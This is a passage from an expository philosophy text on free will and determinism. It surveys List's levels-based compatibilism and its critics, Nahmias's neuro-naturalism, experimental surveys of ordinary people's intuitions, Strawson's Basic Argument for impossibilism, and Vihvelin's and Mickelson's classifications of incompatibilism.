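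The model by itself doesn't show which description matters for free will. List argues that when we ask what is possible *for a person*, we should use our best theories of persons, which include decision theory and everyday psychology. These explain behaviour by supposing that people choose among several options. If a theory can't explain things without supposing that something exists, we have good reason to think it exists, which is also why physicists believe in quarks. List concludes that a person can have more than one possible action even if physics is deterministic. He thinks the Consequence Argument doesn't account for this because it applies "no one has a choice about", which belongs to talk about people, to the laws of physics and the total physical state of the world.

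Cyr and Gilley reply in *No Easy Compatibilism* that the phrase "has a choice about" also applies to physical facts. If it makes sense to ask whether anyone has a choice about there being beer in the fridge, it should make sense to ask the same about there being an electron in a particle collider at CERN. They add that List's opponents could make their whole argument using physical facts. If nobody has a choice about Maria's being in physical state 4, and that state guarantees that her hand is up, then nobody has a choice about her hand being up.

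They also point out that Maria was in one particular state at noon, say 1, rather than in "1, 2 or 3", and state 1 leads only to a raised hand. Someone who knew only that she was undecided couldn't predict her vote, but that person's ignorance doesn't give Maria an alternative. They compare her to someone playing a video game who thinks that two outcomes are open. Different strings of code could have produced the same picture on the screen, but the string actually running allows only one outcome. A player who found this out would conclude that she had no choice.

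For Maria to keep her hand down, the physical state at noon would have had to be 3. So List is in effect saying that she was able to do something that would have required a different past. This is one of the standard compatibilist replies to the Consequence Argument. List hopes to avoid the standard difficulty with it by distinguishing levels, but the model gives no reason to ignore the difference between 1 and 3 when asking what Maria could do.

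John Daniel Wright, in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, tests the idea on a deterministic device that fires atoms at a plate with a slit in it. If an atom passes through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the plate, a green light comes on. Tiny initial differences, which observers can't see, decide which happens. On List's principles, either light can come on at any firing, because "an atom has been fired" covers both atoms that will pass through and atoms that won't. Suppose a detector is added that measures each atom's velocity after release, and it shows that this atom will pass through. Few people would still say that the green light could come on this time. Wright concludes that information about particles does bear on what is possible for larger things.

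He then applies the same reasoning to people. Someone in London thinks on Friday night that she could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but she stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of her body were always going to be in London on Saturday. She can't go without her body, and her body can't go without its atoms. So it seems she couldn't have gone.

List would presumably say that "her atoms could not have been in Manchester" and "she could not have gone to Manchester" use "could" in different senses. The slit experiment is meant to answer this, since it shows that we ordinarily let facts about particles override a coarser description. A compatibilist may doubt that a lamp is a good guide to people, because nobody thinks the lamp has an ability it isn't using, whereas most people think the Londoner does, and dispositional theories of ability explain why. But this objection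 relies on a theory of abilities rather than on levels.

Wright's other complaint concerns responsibility. Decision theory explains what people choose, but it doesn't settle whether they deserve blame. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual without showing that it was justified, and aliens could explain our practice of blame without deciding whether anyone deserves it. List replied in correspondence that responsibility, like choice, belongs to the level of persons and not to particle physics. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the alternatives in decision theory are the ones that blame requires. Steward raises a more basic worry, because she denies List's assumption that a deterministic world could contain agents who face choices.

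### Adding a person or a purpose

Cyr and Gilley argue that two other recent theories face the same problem as List's. One, by Ned Markosian, combines determinism with agent causation. In his example, Yasmin asks Imran for the salt, and he passes it. Her request may be part of a deterministic chain of events that leads to his action, but Imran is also a cause of the action, and Markosian thinks this is enough to make it free. He says that even if nobody has a choice about the remote past, what you do next is partly up to you, because you are one of its causes.

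That is true in one sense of "up to you", but not in the Consequence Argument's sense. If the past and the laws entail that Imran passes the salt, he can't do anything else given that past and those laws, however many causes the action has. Markosian denies that freedom requires being able to do otherwise, so Cyr and Gilley find it puzzling that he answers the Consequence Argument when his own view doesn't require him to.

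Scott Sehon thinks that causes are irrelevant to free will. If Jane goes to a café to meet a friend, her goal explains what she does, and he holds that explanations by goals are not causal. On his view, an action is free to the extent that we can explain it by the agent's goals. Sehon considers two meanings of the incompatibilist's claim that the past "completely fixes" Jane's behaviour. If it means that the past completely explains her behaviour, he thinks it is false, because the past doesn't explain why she went. If it means that the past *causally* explains her behaviour, he sees no reason to conclude that it was outside her control.

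Cyr and Gilley answer with a case from Alfred Mele. Martians secretly take over Norm's body and use rays to produce exactly the movements he intends. Norm's goals still make sense of everything his body does, so Sehon's theory seems to count his behaviour as free. But given his intentions and the rays, he couldn't have done anything else. Likewise, determinism can threaten Jane's ability to stay at home without *explaining* why she went to the café, because entailment is enough. The case is less telling against someone who cares about responsibility rather than alternatives, because Norm would have moved the same way without the Martians.

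Cyr and Gilley think any of the three philosophers could still make progress by using his account of persons, purposes or agents to give a new reason for denying that the past or the laws are fixed.

### The brain as the place where free will happens

In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, Eddy Nahmias describes free will as a set of psychological capacities, including the capacities to imagine several courses of action, assess them, choose one and carry it out. People have these capacities to different degrees, so free will comes in degrees too. He thinks philosophers have neglected imagination in particular. If it never occurs to Maria to ask for the transcript of the alibi witness's testimony, she can't choose to ask for it. None of these capacities requires a break in natural causation, and Nahmias expects psychology and neuroscience to show how they work, as they have begun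 to do for memory and language.

Nahmias uses the name *neuro-naturalism* for the thesis that every mental process involved in a choice is, or is realised in, a complex set of neural processes that obey the laws of nature. The neuroscientists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen have suggested that seeing these processes would make people give up their belief in free will. They imagine a film of your brain choosing between soup and salad, in which red neurons compete with blue ones until one side wins. In *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, Nahmias imagines a film of a harder decision, such as choosing between two job offers over the course of a day. It would show the neurons by which you picture each job, notice what matters to you and change your mind. On his view, the film would show your deliberation itself, not some other process making the choice for you.

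Nahmias supports this with an *interventionist* theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Some causes are stronger than others. Romeo's desire to kiss Juliet is a strong cause of the kiss because he would climb a wall to reach her if there were one, and because he wouldn't kiss her if he wanted to kiss Rosaline. Nahmias calls the strongest cause in this sense the *source* of the outcome. Suppose you accept a job offer because you want challenging work. A slightly different pattern of neurons could have realised the same want and produced the same decision, whereas a different want might have led to a different decision. So the want is a better candidate for the source than the particular neurons are.

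This also gives Nahmias an answer to determinism. If determinism is true, the whole state of the world long ago was sufficient for Maria's vote, but no single thing in the remote past influences her vote nearly as strongly as her own assessment of the evidence does, so the source of the vote is in her. Manipulation is different, according to Nahmias, because a manipulator with enough knowledge and power would adjust her methods until she got the result she wanted. Her intention then has the strongest influence on what the victim does, so the source lies outside him. This would give compatibilists a reason to treat Professor Plum, when neuroscientists manipulate him, differently from an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

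The test works less well when nobody is pursuing a goal. If the freak storm that gave gentle Natalie a killer's values had missed her house, nothing would have ensured that she acquired them another way. The source of the murder therefore seems to be in Natalie, so by Nahmias's test she could be responsible for it. Some compatibilists would accept that, but many people will not.

Turner could accept almost everything that Nahmias says about the brain. Turner asks whether anyone ever has a choice about what her particles do, and Nahmias replaces this with questions about what a decision depends on and how well a person's capacities are working. The answers to these questions can differ from one choice to another, and Nahmias thinks science could show in some cases that a choice was not free. If the film revealed that the tone of voice in which someone made the job offer influenced your decision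 more than any of your reasons did, and you would have rejected that influence had you known about it, he would say that you didn't choose freely.

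## What people without philosophical training find threatening

Nahmias doubts that most people would feel threatened by a film of their own neurons making a decision. Other philosophers have been just as confident about how people react to determinism, but they contradict one another, and until the 2000s hardly anyone had checked who was right. Robert Kane wrote in 1999 that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" and that only clever arguments change their minds, while William Lycan called compatibilism the default position.

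*Natural incompatibilism* is the claim that people without philosophical training think of free will as something determinism would rule out. *Natural compatibilism* is the claim that free will as these people think of it could exist in a deterministic world.

### A computer that predicts a robbery

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, tested these claims with stories. The team, two compatibilists and two incompatibilists, avoided the word "determinism" because in trial runs many people took it to mean the lack of free will. They described a supercomputer that can deduce everything that will ever happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging.

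The participants were undergraduates at Florida State University who had not studied free will. Most of them thought such a computer was impossible, so the questionnaire told them to imagine it existed. Each person read one version and answered one question about it. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| What Jeremy does | Does he act of his own free will? | Does he deserve blame or praise? | Could he have chosen not to? |
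|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76 | 83 | 67 |
| Saves a child | 68 | 88 | 38 |
| Goes jogging | 79 | Not asked | 43 |

Most people therefore didn't treat determinism, described in this way, as a threat. The last column suggests that some agree with Frankfurt that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise. But different people answered each question, so the table doesn't show that any one person held both views. Each group also had only 14 to 22 people. The 76 per cent is 16 people out of 21, a sample too small to distinguish a true figure of 55 per cent from one of 90.

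Perhaps the participants noticed the prediction and overlooked the laws behind it. Being predictable isn't much of a threat to free will, as when Maria's sister bets correctly on the vote. The researchers therefore wrote a second story, in which genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Identical twins grow up in different families, the selfish Jerksons and the kindly Kindersons. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred Jerkson keeps it and Barney Kinderson returns it, and each would have done what the other did if they had swapped families. Of 34 people, 76 per cent said both twins acted of their own free will. In another group, 60 per cent thought Fred deserved blame and 64 per cent thought Barney deserved praise.

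Nahmias and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on whether they understood the story as deterministic. They admit that this may have removed some incompatibilists, since someone who thought Jeremy acted freely might have concluded that his world couldn't be deterministic. They claim only that most people don't show incompatibilist intuitions, not that most people are compatibilists. In a trial run, they also described someone whose brain had been manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way, and almost everyone said he was neither free nor responsible. If that result holds up, ordinary people see a difference between manipulation and determinism that Pereboom denies in his four-case argument.

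### Two universes

Nichols and Knobe (2007) suspected in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* that people's answers depend on how abstract the question is. They asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens. John decides to have French fries, and given everything that had happened before, he *had to* decide as he did. Universe B works the same way except for human decisions, so when Mary chooses French fries, she could have chosen something else. More than 90 per cent said our universe is more like B.

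Some participants then read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these participants, 72 per cent said that Bill is fully morally responsible. Others were asked whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. Since Bill lives in Universe A, the two majorities contradict each other. The length of the story explains at most part of the difference. When a single sentence described Bill stabbing his family, 50 per cent still said that he could be fully responsible, although only 41 people took part in the comparison of this version with the general question about Universe A.

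Nichols and Knobe proposed that people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, which the abstract question brings out, but that anger at Bill stops them from applying it. To test this, they asked about two particular wrongdoers, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, 64 per cent thought the rapist could be fully responsible, but 23 per cent thought the tax cheat could be. In Universe B, the figures were 95 and 89 per cent.

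These results fit the proposal very well, but other researchers had trouble repeating them. In *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, Cova reports that he and Adam Feltz combined all the known attempts in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that emotion made very little difference. He and other colleagues had also questioned patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions. If anger produced the compatibilist answers, these patients should have given fewer of them, but they answered much as healthy people did. The gap between answers to the abstract and concrete questions is robust, though, and researchers have found it in several countries, so it needs another explanation.

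The wording of Universe A may be part of what people find threatening. Björnsson, in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, notes that people are less willing to hold anyone responsible when a story stresses that earlier events *necessitate* later ones than when it presents earlier events only as causing later ones or making them predictable. An incompatibilist can say that the stronger wording merely makes determinism clear, while a compatibilist can say that "had to happen" suggests that John was compelled or that the decision would have come about whatever he wanted.

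### Beliefs and desires that make no difference

Nahmias developed the second suggestion into an explanation of the incompatibilist answers. Someone's mental states are *bypassed* if she would do the same thing whatever she thought, wanted or tried to do. If Maria's were bypassed, her hand would have gone up even if she had believed the alibi. Almost everyone agrees that she would then lack free will, but determinism doesn't imply bypassing, because the past may cause her vote *through* her beliefs. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, distinguish sceptics about free will in the same way. Some say that our willing doesn't cause our actions, while others accept that it does but deny that this gives us enough control.

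The first evidence that people confuse determinism with bypassing came from stories about a fictional planet, Erta, whose inhabitants are much like us. In one story, psychologists have discovered that the Ertans' thoughts, desires and plans completely cause their decisions, and that earlier events and the present situation completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. In the other, neuroscientists have discovered the same thing about processes in the Ertans' brains. According to Cova, a 2006 paper by Nahmias reported that 72 per cent of people given the psychological story said that Ertans can act of their own free will, and 77 per cent said that they deserve credit or blame. For the neural story, the figures were 18 and 19 per cent. Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran compared the two kinds of description in 2007, and Björnsson reports that people were again much readier to hold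 the agents responsible when the description was psychological.

Both stories are equally deterministic, so determinism can't explain why people reacted to them differently. Nahmias thinks people take "neural processes cause the decision" to mean that thoughts and desires don't. This gives some support to the idea that "determinism" stands in for naturalism, since a story about neurons alarmed people who accepted a story about reasons. But neither story left anything to chance, so the comparison can't show whether undetermined neurons would have alarmed people just as much.

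Neural causes don't always seem so alien to people. In a later study, Nahmias and two colleagues described Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month while neuroscientists correctly predict all her decisions, including her vote in an election and her attempts to trick them. In the story, all human mental activity is based on brain activity. Eighty per cent of participants thought that such technology could exist. Nahmias concludes that most people have no detailed theory of the mind that neuroscience could overthrow. The result is evidence against the view that most people are committed to an immaterial soul, although participants could accept that the scanner is possible without thinking that Jill is free.

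Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tried to measure bypassing directly. Some participants read about Universe A, and others read about a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and unfolds in exactly the same way each time. *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) had introduced the second scenario. Everyone then rated statements about free will and responsibility, along with statements about bypassing, such as that what a person wants has no effect on what she ends up being caused to do. The more strongly people agreed that wants, beliefs and decisions have no effect, the less they attributed freedom and responsibility. The correlation was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

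This could also explain why people answer the abstract and concrete questions differently. The story about Bill includes his reason for killing his family, so readers are less likely to think that his desires have no effect on what he does. The abstract question doesn't include anyone's reasons.

### Which judgment comes first

A correlation doesn't show which judgment produces the other. People who think that desires are idle may conclude that nobody is free, or people who think that nobody is free may conclude that desires are idle. In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols defend the second view. They asked 60 people recruited online about either Universe A or Universe B, then used software to search for the causal order that best fit their answers. In the best-fitting order, determinism led to the denial of free will, which led to bypassing. The order that Murray and Nahmias proposed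 fit badly.

Rose and Nichols also point out that the supposed confusion is selective. People don't think determinism makes a volcano's eruption independent of the physical processes before it, or a computer's output independent of its program. If they simply misunderstood determinism, they should make the same mistake about volcanoes and computers.

To find out what is special about people, Rose and Nichols gave 95 participants one of three deterministic stories. In one, John decides to have French fries. In another, he adds 39 and 6 in his head, and in the third an earthquake knocks over a tree. Forty-seven per cent denied that people in John's universe make decisions, whereas 12 per cent denied that people add numbers and nobody denied that trees fall. Those who denied that there are decisions also tended to say that thoughts and wants have no effect on action. Rose and Nichols infer that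 many people think of a decision as something the past does not determine. People who hold that view are not confused when they say that decisions have no effect in a deterministic universe, because on their view it contains no decisions. In the same way, someone who believes in determinism can correctly say that random processes have no effect on behaviour.

Rose and Nichols's ingenious explanation would turn evidence of a mistake into evidence of a deep incompatibilism, but it applies to only some of the people who give incompatibilist answers. Fifty-three per cent said that people in the deterministic universe do make decisions. When Rose and Nichols matched their stories more closely, the average participant leaned towards agreeing that John had made a decision before he ordered his fries, with a score of 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 6.

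Murray and Nahmias had also added an explicit statement that in Universe A people's beliefs, desires and decisions do affect what they do. The proportion giving bypassing answers fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. Rose and Nichols take this as a sign that many people can't make sense of a determined decision, whereas Murray and Nahmias think their participants were unsure what to make of apparently conflicting information.

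Björnsson suggests that both sides misread the answers. He asked 155 people whether earlier events in Universe A cause actions *by* affecting what people believe and want, and 122 agreed at least slightly. People who had said that wants "have no effect" should have disagreed if they meant that wants play no part, but they were slightly more likely to agree. Björnsson thinks they meant that wants have no *independent* effect. On this reading, Maria's desire to convict affects what she does, but only by passing on the influence of earlier events. This is an accurate picture of determinism, though it doesn't settle whether she needs to be an independent source of her actions.

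Cova replies that Björnsson's statement doesn't measure what it was meant to. He wrote stories in which John gets Bill to kill John's aunt by controlling Bill's body, by giving him an irresistible urge, or by paying him. On average, people slightly agreed that John had worked through Bill's beliefs and wants even when John had taken over Bill's body. They also tended to say that what Bill wants "has no effect" when John had implanted the urge, presumably because they were thinking of what Bill *really* wants. Cova concludes that people who confuse determinism with bypassing think determinism cuts them off from their deepest values. This rescues the hypothesis but creates a problem for it, because the idea that the past gave Maria desires that aren't truly hers is hard to distinguish from the incompatibilist's own objection.

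Cova's reply to the computer search is stronger. He simulated data for 200 participants in which bypassing caused the denial of free will, and added random error to the bypassing scores. The same software then picked the wrong causal order. Since real participants interpret "has no effect" in different ways, their bypassing scores probably contain plenty of error. So the search doesn't establish Rose and Nichols's order, though it doesn't support Murray and Nahmias's either.

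### Reading indeterminism into the story

Compatibilist answers might rest on a mistake too. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer, who had helped design the supercomputer study, joined Rose, Nichols and Wesley Buckwalter in arguing that many people never accept that Jeremy's future is fixed. They imagine his choice as open, as they do ordinary choices, and then judge him free. The researchers asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the computer predicted. Only 47 per cent of those who read about a particular person answered 0, and only 32 per cent of those who read an abstract version did.

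Cova reanalysed their data by separating the people who answered 0 from the rest. The table gives the percentages of people who tended to agree that the person had free will or was fully morally responsible.

| Story and judgment | Saw no chance of acting otherwise | Saw some chance |
|---|---|---|
| Particular person: free will | 48 | 78 |
| Particular person: fully responsible | 62 | 79 |
| Abstract: free will | 21 | 78 |
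| Abstract: fully responsible | 41 | 82 |

Some of the support for free will in the earlier surveys evidently came from people who hadn't accepted the story. Those who had accepted it were divided over whether a particular person had free will, and most of those given the abstract version denied free will. Cova emphasises the 62 per cent because he defines free will as the control that moral responsibility requires and thinks judgments of responsibility are the better guide to it. On that definition the data lean towards natural compatibilism, at least for particular people, but they don't if one goes by what people say about "free will". He adds that the 0 group probably still contains people who confused determinism with bypassing, which would make the compatibilist figures too low.

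It is also unclear how many people believe that human choices are open. The preference for Universe B suggests that nearly everyone does. In 2004 Nichols found that children and adults were less likely to say that a girl had to steal a candy bar, given that everything beforehand was the same, than that a pot of water had to boil under the same condition. But when Cova and Thibaut Giraud asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine being trapped in a time loop, 72.5 per cent expected everyone else to behave the same way each time unless the time traveller intervened. Of these, 79 per cent said that a man who kills his neighbour in every loop acts freely, and 91 per cent said that he is responsible. A libertarian could reply that expecting repetition isn't quite the same as accepting determinism, because someone might freely make the same choice every time.

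Sam Murray, who has worked on the question with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, suspects that people who haven't taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism. If so, they have no view about whether it is compatible with free will. In one of the three researchers' studies, a fair number of participants agreed that a person would perform an action no matter what, but also that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even if everything beforehand had been the same.

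Murray made this argument in reply to Knobe, who argues in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that researchers should stop rewriting their stories to get more sensible answers. Knobe thinks the people who give strange answers are accurately reporting an extreme incompatibilism. They say that someone in a deterministic universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Knobe infers that they think determinism would leave computers working normally but would destroy human self-control. He accepts that the same people also have compatibilist intuitions, and he thinks philosophers have the same conflicting intuitions but, unlike them, are bothered by the conflict.

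Contradictory answers fit both proposals, as Murray conceded, since people can have a concept and still apply it inconsistently. Knobe's proposal better explains why the answers follow a pattern, in which people treat decisions and computers differently, and also treat resisting temptation and giving in to it differently. But a pattern in how people think about decisions doesn't prove that they have understood determinism.

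### What surveys can show about "free will"

The surveys bear most directly on claims about common sense. Kane and Lycan each said, in effect, that their opponents have to argue against what everyone already thinks, and neither claim looks secure. When Nichols and Knobe told 19 people that the abstract and concrete answers conflict and asked them to choose, ten kept the view that nobody in Universe A can be responsible and nine kept the view that Bill is responsible.

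Whether this matters to the philosophical dispute depends on what "free will" means. Van Inwagen uses it as a technical term for the ability to do otherwise, and surveys of ordinary people don't show what a technical term means. Nahmias and colleagues reply that a philosopher who uses the term this way can no longer appeal to common sense. They add that most philosophers want a concept tied to praise and blame, and that it would be odd if a theory of that concept had no connection with how people praise and blame each other.

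A survey about Universe A doesn't test the Consequence Argument. The argument is that if nobody has a choice about the past and the laws, then Maria has no choice about her vote. Whether that follows doesn't depend on how many people think it does. People might also apply their own standards correctly and still be wrong, because the standards are faulty. Nichols and Knobe compare this possibility with psychologists' explanation of why people make systematic mistakes about probability.

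The participants were also mostly American students and people recruited online, who answered in English. Cova cites 2021 work by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues that found that some cultures lack a word equivalent to "free will", although attributing responsibility seems to be universal. Surveys about blame may therefore apply to people in general, while surveys about "free will" may reflect how the phrase is used in English. Even if most people do mean something by "free will" that determinism rules out, a compatibilist could argue that they should mean something else.

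## Two meanings of "incompatible", and the view that free will is impossible

People who say that nobody in a deterministic universe deserves blame may not be reacting to determinism. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that nobody is truly responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. His core argument is that nothing can be the cause of itself, but to be truly responsible for what she does, a person would have to be the cause of herself, at least in certain mental respects. The argument convinced almost all the students he discussed the topic with.

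### The Basic Argument

Strawson calls this the Basic Argument, and in longer versions he explains why a person would have to cause herself. Applied to Maria's vote, one of them runs as follows:

1. Maria votes guilty for a reason, and which reasons move her depends on what she is like mentally: her values, preferences and ideals.
2. So to be truly responsible for the vote, she must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in certain respects.
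3. To be truly responsible for being like that, she must have consciously chosen to be like that, and have succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But she could make such a choice only if she already had values and preferences to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for that choice, she must be truly responsible for those earlier values and preferences, so she must have chosen them too.
6. She would have needed still earlier values to choose those, and so on without end.
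7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so Maria isn't truly responsible for her vote.

Suppose Maria votes guilty partly because she trusts the police more than she trusts the defendant's friends. Perhaps at twenty she decided to become someone who respects authority because she already admired order, and she may have had some earlier reason for cultivating that admiration. But if we go back far enough, we reach a small child whose heredity and early experience made her what she was, and nobody thinks the child was responsible for those.

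Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Maria could resolve to be more sceptical of the police and succeed, but whether she tries, and how far she succeeds, depends on what she is already like. A random event in her brain could also make her more sceptical, but she wouldn't be responsible for that event, so it couldn't make her responsible for her scepticism.

By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that some people could justly suffer forever in hell for what they did. One can believe in this kind of responsibility without believing in hell. Strawson traces the belief to everyday moments of choice. In his example, you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake, and someone on the steps of the shop is shaking a tin for Oxfam. What you do next seems entirely up to you, and it will still seem so even if you accept the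 Basic Argument.

Compatibilists often reply that nobody needs responsibility of this ultimate kind. *The Bounds of Freedom* (Strawson, 2002) presents their position in its most confident form, which says that a normal, self-conscious adult who acts without compulsion is fully responsible for what she does, whatever philosophers decide about how she came to be that way. Hobart similarly answered that people blame a person for her act, not for making her character. Strawson agrees that this is true in an important sense of "responsible", but he insists that most people also believe in a stronger kind of responsibility, which compatibilists can't supply. Even if he is right about what people believe, they might not need the stronger kind. Campbell and colleagues note that some philosophers think a more modest sort of control would be enough to justify praise, blame, forgiveness and punishment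 as we practise them.

It is also unclear whether common sense consistently demands self-creation. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some of our ordinary ideas about responsibility support the requirement and others contradict it. He draws on the debate about *moral luck*, which concerns cases where someone seems responsible for something partly beyond her control. In the standard example, a careless lorry driver kills a child who runs into the road. Many people blame him more than an equally careless driver who meets no child, although neither controlled whether a child would appear. If people let luck affect blame in this way, they are making exceptions to the principle behind the Basic Argument.

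Libertarians can object to step 1. In one version, Strawson writes that what a person intentionally does "flows necessarily from how you are", given the circumstances as she sees them. No libertarian would accept this about every free choice. On Robert Kane's account, Maria, when torn, could choose either way while being exactly as she is. Other versions require only that she does what she does *because* of what she is like. Kane could accept that, but it leaves open whether what she is like settles how she votes. Strawson then has to add that whatever is left unsettled is a matter of chance, for which she isn't responsible, and this is the luck objection again. Against libertarians, the Basic Argument is therefore only as strong as the luck objection, while its strength against compatibilists depends on whether blame presupposes ultimate responsibility.

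### Why impossibilism upsets the two camps

If the Basic Argument is sound, and free will is the control that true responsibility requires, then *impossibilism* is true, and beings like us couldn't have free will under any laws of nature. That conclusion doesn't follow if free will is just the ability to do otherwise, as it is for van Inwagen, because the Basic Argument doesn't imply that Maria was unable to keep her hand down.

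Incompatibilism is usually defined as the view that no deterministic world contains free people. This definition makes every impossibilist an incompatibilist, since if free will is impossible, no world contains free people. But incompatibilists have traditionally also claimed that if determinism were true, people would lack free will *because* it was true. Strawson can't claim this, since he thinks that Maria would be no more responsible if the laws left her vote open.

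An example in Campbell and colleagues shows how odd this result is. Round squares can't exist, so no possible world contains both a round square and a kitten, but kittens aren't what makes round squares impossible. On Strawson's view, determinism likewise isn't what makes true responsibility impossible.

Kadri Vihvelin proposes a remedy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on arguments for incompatibilism. She calls a possible world a "free will world" if at least one creature in it that isn't godlike has free will. (The restriction matters because some people think that God could be the cause of himself.) She then divides the views into three:

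- *Compatibilism*: there are free will worlds, and some of them are deterministic.
- *Incompatibilism*: there are free will worlds, but none of them is deterministic.
- *Impossibilism*: there are no free will worlds.

On the two-way division, either compatibilism or incompatibilism has to be true, but on Vihvelin's three-fold classification both can be false, because impossibilism might be true instead. Her classification makes Strawson an impossibilist rather than an incompatibilist. A fatalist such as Richard Taylor is also an impossibilist, since there are truths about the future in indeterministic worlds too.

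On this scheme, compatibilists and incompatibilists both think that free will is possible. Mickelson (2015) explains in *A critique of Vihvelin's Three-fold Classification* that Vihvelin uses this shared assumption to argue that incompatibilists have more to prove. Both sides have to show that some possible world contains free people, but incompatibilists also have to show that only indeterministic worlds do.

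### Two objections to the three-fold classification

Michael McKenna objected in 2010 that Vihvelin's definition of incompatibilism is too narrow. He described a philosopher who thinks that deterministic laws take away free will in one way and indeterministic laws in another. This philosopher believes that no possible world contains free people, so Vihvelin has to classify the view as impossibilism, not incompatibilism. Yet the philosopher agrees with traditional incompatibilists that people in deterministic worlds lack free will because of determinism. McKenna would define incompatibilism by that belief and leave open whether free will is possible in other worlds.

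Vihvelin can answer that the question about determinism doesn't arise for an impossibilist, because if Maria can't have free will at all, it is pointless to ask whether she can have it if determinism is true.

Mickelson thinks this answer mixes up two questions. Impossibilism settles whether free will and determinism can exist together, but not whether determinism would take free will away. Suppose someone believes that the laws of nature had to be deterministic and that deterministic laws undermine free will. She concludes that free will is impossible solely because of determinism, so she has to decide whether determinism takes free will away before she can decide whether free will is possible.

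Mickelson also finds that Vihvelin's definition fails by Vihvelin's own standard. Vihvelin rejected the two-way definition because it leaves out the idea that people would lack free will *because* determinism was true. But "there are free will worlds, and none of them is deterministic" leaves that idea out too, since it doesn't explain why no one in the deterministic worlds has free will.

Her last complaint is that, on both Vihvelin's definition and the usual one, a single free person in a single deterministic world is enough to make compatibilism true. This would hold even if, in another deterministic world, the laws somehow deprived one person of free will but left her identical twin free. Compatibilists normally make the more general claim that determinism as such doesn't threaten anybody's free will. This criticism matters less than the others, because a philosopher who showed that one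 determined person could be free would probably do so with an account of freedom that applied to many.

### Existing together and taking away

An ambiguity in "incompatible" underlies these disputes. In everyday speech, the word implies that two things conflict with each other, as when one medicine interferes with another. Logicians use it in a weaker sense, for statements that can't both be true, whatever the reason.

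Mickelson introduced a separate word for the weaker idea in her doctoral thesis, *Free Will Fundamentals* (2012), which she wrote under the name Demetriou. Two things are *incompossible* if they can't exist together, for whatever reason. *Incompossibilism* is the view that free will and determinism can't exist together, which is weaker than the view that determinism takes free will away.

The difference resembles the one between correlation and causation. Mickelson's chapter in Campbell and colleagues uses the standard example of ice-cream sales and murder rates, which rise and fall together. Neither causes the other, but hot weather raises both. We could use one to predict the other, but closing ice-cream parlours wouldn't reduce murders. Similarly, if no deterministic world contains free people, we can infer from the truth of determinism that Maria isn't free, but not that determinism makes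 her unfree.

Mickelson accordingly divides the problem of free will and determinism into two. The *correlation problem* is whether an ordinary human being could have free will in a deterministic world. Someone who answers no then faces the *explanation problem*, which is to say which requirement of free will a person in that world would fail to meet and what would stop them from meeting it.

God's foreknowledge offers a philosophical parallel to the hot weather. Suppose that deterministic laws take away free will, and that God knows what everyone will do because he can work it out from those laws and the early state of the universe. Then nobody is free in any world where God has this kind of knowledge, but the knowledge isn't what takes away their freedom. The laws do that and, separately, allow God to foresee what people will do. Strawson's position is more extreme. He thinks that true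 responsibility is impossible in itself, so its absence from deterministic worlds needs no explanation that involves their laws. He also doesn't think that some third thing produces both determinism and the lack of true responsibility, as the weather produces both ice-cream sales and murders.

Until recently, few philosophers noticed the explanation problem, because their shared assumptions about free will settled it. Suppose someone thinks that free will is an ability to do otherwise and that people could have it, but concludes that no determined person does. The ability she has in mind must then require more than one possible future, given the same past and laws. Determinism leaves only one, so it is obviously what takes the ability away. This reasoning is good, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks that free will is something else or that nobody could have it.

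Mickelson sorts the possible answers to the second part of the explanation problem by kinds of luck, where "luck" means anything beyond a person's control. *Causal luck* concerns how the world develops from one state to the next. *Circumstantial luck* concerns conditions outside the person, such as the state of the universe before she was born. *Constitutive luck* concerns what she is like. Blaming determinism means blaming causal luck, alone or together with circumstantial luck, because nobody chose the laws or the remote past.

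Blaming causal luck is an incomplete explanation. Determinism is a thesis, so it can't itself take away free will, but some feature of the worlds it describes could. One candidate is that the laws are strict, so they leave only one possible outcome. Another is that the laws govern events rather than merely summarise them. The difference matters because probabilistic laws might govern events too, so the falsity of determinism wouldn't by itself satisfy a philosopher who objects to governing laws as such.

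Whatever is said to take free will away must also be able to stop a person from meeting the requirement for free will. Strict laws are a good explanation if free will requires that Maria be able to vote either way given exactly the same past and laws. They are a poor explanation if it requires that she create herself, since she couldn't do that under any other laws either.

### Manipulation arguments as answers to the explanation problem

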